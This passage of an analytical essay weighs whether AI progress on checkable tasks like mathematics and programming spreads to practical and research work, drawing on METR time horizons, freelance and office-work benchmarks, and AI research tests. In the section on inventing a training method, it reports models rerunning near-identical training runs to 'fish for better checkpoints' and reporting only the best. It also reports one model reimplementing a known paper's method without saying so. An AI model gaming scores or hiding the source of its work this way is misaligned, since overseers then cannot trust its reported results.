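Uninterrupted improvement is consistent with the prediction of a lower plateau, because curves with different limits can look alike for a long time. Suppose two abilities follow standard S-shaped curves, both starting at 5 percent and initially growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, but one levels off at 100 percent and the other at 60. After one year they would reach 12.5 and 11.9 percent, a difference too small for most tests to detect. They would reach 51 and 39 percent after three years, and 89 and 56 after five. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

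The results from Yin and colleagues look more like what Ord predicted, since practice with an exact checker improved conversational quality only up to a point. But direct training with a reward model improved it well beyond that point, so the limit came from the kind of practice, not from conversation itself. Even if Ord is right about transfer, developers can get past a plateau wherever they find a good enough substitute for a checker.

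An AI company could settle the dispute by training copies of one large model with increasing amounts of practice on checkable tasks and no direct practice on certain hard-to-check tasks, such as drafting a negotiating plan or advising a manager. Experts would then compare the copies' answers on the hard-to-check tasks without knowing which copy had written which. If Ord is right, the experts' preference for the more practised copies would level off while scores in mathematics kept rising. If hard-to-check abilities follow the same curve because skill carries over, both would keep rising.

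The company would also have to choose the tasks in advance, include some from fields other than software, and publish what the model had trained on. As with the audit of legal memos, a sample of about 400 is large enough to detect a modest preference, and the experts' time would cost very little compared with training the models.

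## How far practical work lags, in level and in rate

The argument concludes that AI progress will stay in narrow domains or spread beyond them slowly. Measurements of practical work test this more directly than transfer experiments do. However, a domain can lag by being behind today or by improving more slowly, and people often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

### Being behind and improving slowly

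A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. Suppose models have a horizon of 100 minutes at programming and two minutes at using office software, and both horizons double every four months. Going from two minutes to 100 is a 50-fold increase, which takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings, so office software is about 23 months behind programming. The lag stays at 23 months as long as both trends continue.

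Suppose models also start with a horizon of 100 minutes at planning events, but that this horizon doubles only every 20 months. After two years, the programming horizon has doubled six times, to 107 hours, while the event-planning horizon has doubled 1.2 times, to just under four hours. The programming horizon is then 28 times as long. Still doubling every 20 months, the event-planning horizon will take another eight years to reach 107 hours.

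The argument's conclusion needs something like the second case, a lag in rate. If practical work followed programming with a constant delay of two years, it would be odd to call AI progress narrow, or even very slow to spread. A low test score shows only that models are behind. To find the rate of improvement, researchers have to measure the same kind of work in the same way at different times.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

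METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

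Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β measures how strongly length affects success. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that value, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, so for these METR assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

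| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating desktop programs and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use resembles the office software in the example. METR put it about two years behind the first group and improving at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the gap. OSWorld's creators traced 75 percent of failures on their benchmark to such clicks. METR doubted that they also explained the poor results on WebArena, the other computer-use benchmark, where an agent can read a page's code instead of looking at a picture of it.

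Tesla's driving looks more like the event planning. METR measured how long the software drives between failures and found that this time doubled about 0.6 times a year. The rare situations discussed earlier are a more plausible explanation for the slow rate than a shortage of ordinary recordings. Driving was also the only domain in the comparison with data from real use instead of a benchmark, so the slow rate might reflect the difference between tests and real use as much as anything particular to cars, but one domain isn't enough to tell.

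METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it listed several reasons for caution. Many of the benchmarks had no proper human timings; METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed his own attempts at one set of mathematics problems. Computer use was the only domain with a short horizon, so the comparison couldn't show whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. METR also noted that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

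Computer use has improved since then but remains a weakness. If its horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have grown from about two minutes in March 2025 to about half an hour in July 2026. That month, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described agents working in a full desktop environment with more than 30 professional programs, from video editors to spreadsheets. It still described using such programs competently as the kind of skill at which agents are weakest. This agrees with METR's finding that computer use was behind, but it is little evidence of whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

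### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's software tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. The set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the results became imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

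On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a larger collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old collection, and others are more open-ended.

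The trend has continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth from 100 minutes in spring 2025 to 40 hours in autumn 2026 is about 4.6 doublings in 18 months, or about one every four months, which is close to the reported rate.

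The rate is also better established than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but does not change their doubling time.

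Another statistical problem affects comparisons between domains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, its time horizon could have risen quickly from 2 minutes to 30 with only a modest gain in ability. It would have appeared to be catching up with programming, then slowed down after passing 30 minutes.

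METR's new collection also contains tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results support the argument, because the same models were completing week-long tasks whose results a computer could check.

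The results show that models are behind at these tasks, but not how quickly they are improving. Even if the best designs had gone from hopeless to nearly useful within a year, METR would have counted none as useful at either date. How bad the result is also depends on how many human designs the same researchers would reject. The philosophical task is a less clear example of what the argument predicts, because people may dispute its goal, as they do in essay writing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but welcomed METR's attempt to measure them.

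### Freelance projects with human judges

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, has produced comparable results over most of a year. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that the freelancers needed 29 hours and charged about $600 per project on average. One project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to fit a recorded voice-over. Another was a floor plan of a flat with realistic pictures of its redesigned bathroom. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

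When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects. Press reports of 16.1 percent differ by less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. These results predate stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the models. Brand and Burnham explain that agents in the first tests had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July, the agents had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised their drafts until it accepted them. But the longer time limit and most of the better software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent, so they can't account for most of the rise. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared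 with $50 for the other two models in July. The Center for AI Safety set the higher budget to cover Fable 5's higher price per token, not to allow more work.

A sixfold rise in nine months is strong evidence that AI is improving at practical work, even though the projects have no automatic checker and many require design skills that are hard to put into a rubric. But the level is still low. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects as examples of the system's progress, and says a client would have accepted none of them. Fable 5 designed a ring, for instance, whose prongs were too crude for professional work.

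The score is also a poor guide to how useful the agents are. If an agent's work replaces a $600 freelancer in 15.8 percent of projects, trying it on every project saves an average of about $95 per project. That is less than Fable 5's budget of $150, so a client whose agent spent the whole budget every time would lose money. A client who knew which projects the agent was good at, or who could use work that was nearly good enough, would do better.

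### Why people still do the judging

Human judges are slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. This judge inspected both versions of a project in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much work from four older models as the human judges did, then used it on two newer models.

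| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances, or about two thirds, were mistakes. A company that used this judge to train GPT-5.5 would mostly reward unacceptable work, as in the earlier calculation about lenient checkers.

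One project shows what such a judge can miss. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around. Agents find this kind of computer use difficult, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

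The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Like the robot simulator that overestimated every model, it could help decide which of two versions is better, but not whether either is good enough to sell.

### When longer tasks are no harder

The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons for these projects and concluded that it couldn't. A horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for the model, but on the Remote Labor Index, success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving computer game, although a skilled person can do both fairly quickly. They take only minutes to finish some programming and digital art projects that would take a person many hours.

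METR had encountered the same problem with videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mainly because answering a question about a long video may require watching only a few seconds of it.

METR's headline therefore does not mean that AI can do a week of any kind of work. The horizon is a good measure for software because a longer program usually has more parts that all have to be right. When the obstacle is one skill the model lacks, such as hearing which notes a guitarist played, the length of the job hardly matters. The example of the domain that stays 23 months behind also assumes that both domains have a meaningful horizon, but for much practical work nobody can draw the two curves.

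### Office work with the instructions included

AI does better on other tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, with 30 tasks for each. Experts wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment manufacturer, and other experts compare the AI's answer with a professional's. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests for Epoch AI, alongside the Remote Labor Index.

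| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 480 | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time a person needs | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Judge | AI with a rubric | Human experts | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The shortest tasks did not have the highest score. This is only weak evidence about task length, because the benchmarks count success differently, and Mercor's experts had revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent on GDPval consists of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. This figure does not by itself show that AI could already do most office work by February 2026.

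Brand and Burnham explain why it couldn't. GDPval gives the model complete instructions and only the files it needs, and has it deliver its work in one go. In a real office, somebody asks for a quotation and forgets to mention the delivery date. The prices are in one of three spreadsheets, two of them out of date, and a colleague knows that this customer always gets a discount. Finding these things out may take longer than writing the quotation. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but in all three benchmarks the model can't ask the client what they want or show them a draft.

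For this reason, Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do. On this account, every job includes some work that can be handed over with clear instructions and some that consists of working out what those instructions should be. A GDPval score is evidence only about the first kind, and practical work as a whole can't be described as a single domain that trails programming by some number of months.

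### From cheap scoring to fast progress

Popular benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are quick to score, as Wei acknowledged. METR notes that easy scoring also makes a task easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, so benchmarks overrepresent the work that AI learns most easily.

Suppose a fifth of all work is easy to score and its time horizon doubles three times a year, while the rest is hard to score and its horizon doubles once a year. The average for all work is 1.4 doublings a year. If nine tenths of benchmark tasks come from the work that is easy to score, the benchmarks will show an average of 2.8 doublings a year, twice the true figure. This error comes from the mix of tasks, so it would occur even if every task were measured correctly, and adding more benchmarks with the same mix would not reduce it.

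Publishing a benchmark can also speed up progress on its tasks, because companies competing for the highest score have a reason to collect data and build practice environments for similar work. METR adds that researchers may prefer to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, since a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest.

The Remote Labor Index reduces this bias by paying human judges, but it still includes only projects whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening. That is why so many of the projects are pictures, videos and music. It leaves out work that produces nothing to submit, such as calming down an angry supplier.

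Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

### Work inside the AI companies

Records of actual AI use avoid much of this selection. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

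OpenAI followed this in November with figures on how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

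The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent reliability instead of 50. For the same models, the horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI finds internally and 41 times what Google reports in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. For the most advanced AI on 1 September, Naam calculates an implied horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

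OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of both claims. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, and fitting METR's formula to each month's pair of success rates, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
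| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the claim that real work lags far behind the benchmarks holds up. The 50 percent horizon is 2.2 hours, roughly 18 times shorter than the horizon of about a week on METR's tasks. Agents perform much worse on a company's own systems than on tests, just as robots do when they leave a simulator.

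Whether the gap is widening depends on how reliable the agent has to be. At 50 percent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80 percent, it barely grew. But neither group of tasks had a success rate anywhere near 80 percent, so the 80 percent horizons extend the curve far beyond the data. If the curve had been equally steep in both months, with METR's usual β of 0.6, both horizons would have more than tripled. The evidence that agents are behind on real work is much stronger than the evidence that they are improving slowly at it.

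High reliability is also a harsh standard for real work, because some requests are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system that the agent has no permission to open. If 15 percent of requests are like this, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With a β of 0.6, this cuts the 80 percent horizon from a fifth of the agent's 50 percent horizon on feasible tasks to about a twenty-fifth, with no change in skill. Critics raised a similar objection to Naam's essay. There is also a bias in the other direction, since employees are unlikely to give agents work they expect the agents to fail at.

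Naam's larger figures also compare the companies' records with a calculated number. Nobody observed a model completing 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five; Naam derived the figure from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, using their past relation to METR's horizons. The factors of 33 and 41 depend on the same conversion, but they are fairer comparisons because they concern the same models.

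Naam said little about Anthropic because the company has published less data of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI's figures also differ widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the argument that performance depends entirely on having a reliable checker, because programming is the practical skill that AI companies train most heavily, and this code can be tested for speed and correct output. The difficulty probably comes from fitting new code into a large system when some of its requirements are known to the people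 who built it but not written down.

Even so, the company's researchers find the agents worth paying for. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of the researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task with a 46 percent chance of success, and does the task personally if the agent fails. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends an average of just under two hours instead of three. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task without it.

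## Whether progress spreads from narrow to broad domains

AI's practical abilities have improved over the past year, and coding agents that fail half the time already save researchers work. But this trend doesn't explain how AI's lead in mathematics and programming would spread to law, nursing or running a project. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether the trend will last.

### Four routes

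The transfer route relies on one general model. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called it the generalisation-based approach in "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020). Developers train a system on some tasks, and it handles others with little or no further training. One of his examples was the job of chief executive. Nobody can run a company millions of times for practice, and decisions take months or years to play out. Human executives instead adapt general skills they already have. This route is incompatible with premise 4, the claim that skill at checkable tasks carries over only weakly. If the route works, models should improve even at work for which nobody has collected data. The transfer experiments found some improvement of this kind, but direct practice helped far more.

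On the collection route, developers cover the economy one domain at a time, producing recordings, simulators and graders for each. Eric Drexler described an early version in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019). He expected AI to grow as a collection of separate services, each doing a bounded job, along with services that develop new services. Together they could do practically all human work, even if none of them was a general agent.

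The collection route is an argument against premise 3, that nobody can cheaply fix the shortage of scores and examples. If 10,000 expert-written tasks cost $35 million, the same number for each of the 867 occupations in the US government's classification would cost about $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a large AI company could afford it. It is much less clear that 10,000 tasks are enough to learn a job, or that a rubric can capture the job. Progress by this route would be uneven, reaching large and well-paid professions first and small ones years later.

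The deployment route also contradicts premise 3, but its data come from paid work, as they do for Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines. On this route, ability should follow use and grow fastest where mistakes do little harm. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* accepts that AI may have to learn by doing, but says this is hard to imagine for running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim. Users' reactions are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a customer may accept a contract without noticing a flaw in it. The developer may then wrongly count the contract as good.

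The research route uses AI to find learning methods that need less data. It also conflicts with premise 3, because a shortage matters less to a learner that can manage with the existing data. Progress would be less gradual than on the other routes. Practical work might improve slowly for a while as AI research speeds up, and then many domains could improve at once, including some for which nobody had collected data. Slow progress at practical work so far is therefore poor evidence against this route. It is also the only route on which the lead in checkable work would itself remove the shortage elsewhere, provided that AI research is checkable enough for machines to become good at it.

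### How checkable AI research is

Some AI research is almost as easy to score as a game. Prime Intellect had AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed error rate at predicting unseen text in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and had to find improvements themselves. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes turning two research problems into similar scored environments. In one, an automated search found a training method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

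A company could check sample efficiency in the same way. It could give every candidate learning method the same 1,000 examples from dozens of exactly scored tasks, then rank the methods by how well the trained models do on new problems. This comparison doesn't require a way to score tasks like negotiation.

The choice of what to study is much harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Even then, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the test's verdicts only 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, which, with only 92 pairs, is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected by chance.

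For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025. They judged the proposals by comparing them with what researchers published in 2026, rather than by asking for opinions. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research, but matched its concrete approaches far less well. However, this method counts an idea that nobody else had as a miss, even if it was better than anything researchers published.

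The same division appears outside AI research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results when somebody else has chosen the problem. It has eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison.

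Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor built for AI work, within a total of 120 hours. The 24 human experts had the same limits and the same coding agent, but no AI help with designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. This efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

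The other measure, the final score regardless of computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 1.0 after 40 hours of computing, and every doubling of computing adds 0.1. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, making it twice as efficient as the expert, and finishes the 40 hours with 1.1. A model that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 in 10 hours, making it four times as efficient, and finishes with 1.2. The second model is therefore twice as efficient as the first, but its final score is only 9 percent higher.

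The efficiency figure is the relevant one for a company that wants more research out of its processors. The final score is better evidence of whether models find solutions that people would miss. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made the tasks easy to check and the feedback quick, so the result may overstate progress on slower research.

They also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that eight small tasks represent research at the leading companies.

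### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem set by Epoch AI, which also had a clear score. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. In the paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

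Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent, and they think Sol had copied earlier methods. Fable 5 found nothing that helped.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If a method's score typically varies by a point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method does nothing to improve the score. A useless method can therefore score well on a noisy test, just as a wrong answer can get past a lenient checker. Someone would have to require fresh runs of the winning method to expose this.

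GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but that wasn't enough to solve the problem either. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. The models evidently also had difficulty carrying out a good idea. The task had an exact score throughout, so a missing checker can't explain the failure.

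### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research tasks with no score to optimise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One question was how a language model's personas work and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

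They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to faulty machines and hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their best ideas after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

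The agents' use of criticism is more worrying for the research route. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could serve as a checker for reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs does, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

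Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. Beforehand, the group's median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was a fairly cautious 30 percent.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of a whole company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

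Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

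METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. The headline estimate is still higher than many had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

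For AI progress to double in pace, researchers' work must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a range of four to nine. She raises the estimate to about ten to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

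### How far these results conflict

Most of the findings about AI's research ability are compatible, even though a quick reading suggests that AI designs experiments better than experts, can't invent a training method, writes papers that deserve rejection, and has doubled the speed of research at a leading company.

The tests used different human standards. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people who had a few days, while Owen and Bye compared them with a published success, the best of many attempts by many researchers. The models also differ. Opus 5.5 came out around September, a few months after the models in the two less favourable tests, and that is a long time if efficiency doubles every three months.

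The figures for Anthropic are possible without an AI that can do research alone. People there can choose the problem, reject bad ideas and leave the agents to run hundreds of experiments, which Kirgis and colleagues found the agents could do. This may save a supervisor weeks of work, even if the papers an agent writes on its own deserve rejection.

There is still disagreement about how much AI progress depends on the kind of judgement that agents lack. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. If it is mostly the latter, agents can already do much of the AI research that could extend progress to broader domains. But if new learning methods come from the kind of project on which the agents failed, faster experiments will help only until people run short of good ideas to test. The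 existing evidence favours the claim that AI greatly speeds up research under human direction. Evidence that it can direct the research itself is weak, though none of it concerns the newest models.

### From faster research to smaller data needs

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so faster progress at Anthropic may not extend to practical work. Acceleration can shrink or widen the gap between domains, depending on whether it reaches both. In the earlier example, office software is about 23 months behind programming when both double every four months. If both start doubling every two months, the lag shrinks to about 11 months. If only programming speeds up, its lead grows by three doublings in a year, and office software will then need about 35 months to reach the level programming has by that time.

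A more sample-efficient method would make slow feedback less of an obstacle. If a task took a billion day-long attempts to learn, 10,000 learners working in parallel would need about 274 years. With a method that needed a thousandth as many attempts, they would finish in 100 days, which is still slow but feasible.

But researchers would have developed such a method on tasks with fast, exact scores, because they need those scores to compare methods. The method might therefore rely on prompt, accurate feedback. If so, it could learn a new game from ten attempts but learn much less from ten building projects, a problem similar to the sim-to-real gap. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, and testing it at full size is expensive. Even a method that works in both can't extract information that the data don't contain.

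Even so, a method that gets only part of the way to human sample efficiency would be enough for the research route to work, and it would make Premise 3 much weaker in many domains at once.

### Todd's case for fast spread

In December 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published the most direct reply to the argument that AI will stay narrow, *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Todd (2026) accepts that models do best at checkable tasks, but objects that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on other tasks.

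Todd's main premise is that progress is fast wherever anyone measures it. In LMCA, a test from the safety organisation Redwood Research, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of the realistic tasks in Harvey LAB in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November.

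LMCA is good evidence because it gives a rate of improvement in a field with almost no checkable answers. But a test that scores agreement with experts can't show a model surpassing them, so the trend is evidence that models can catch up with experts and little evidence about whether they will go further. The test also has models judge arguments, which is easier than coming up with them.

Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. About 20 percent of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, but they earn only about 10 percent of revenue, so on average they earn less than half as much as other books. These figures show that AI has made books easy to write and that readers will buy some of them. Readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but a passage is easier to write well than a novel.

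Todd's next premise is that tasks are checkable to different degrees, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, only more slowly. This challenges premises 2 and 3, and the results with rubrics and reward models support it. But the size of the delay matters a great deal, and it could range from months, when a grader is right most of the time, to decades, when a task takes ten years to give its result.

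Todd disputes premise 4, arguing that models generalise from checkable tasks to others. Experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Training on mathematics improved models' conversation about half as much as training directly on conversation did.

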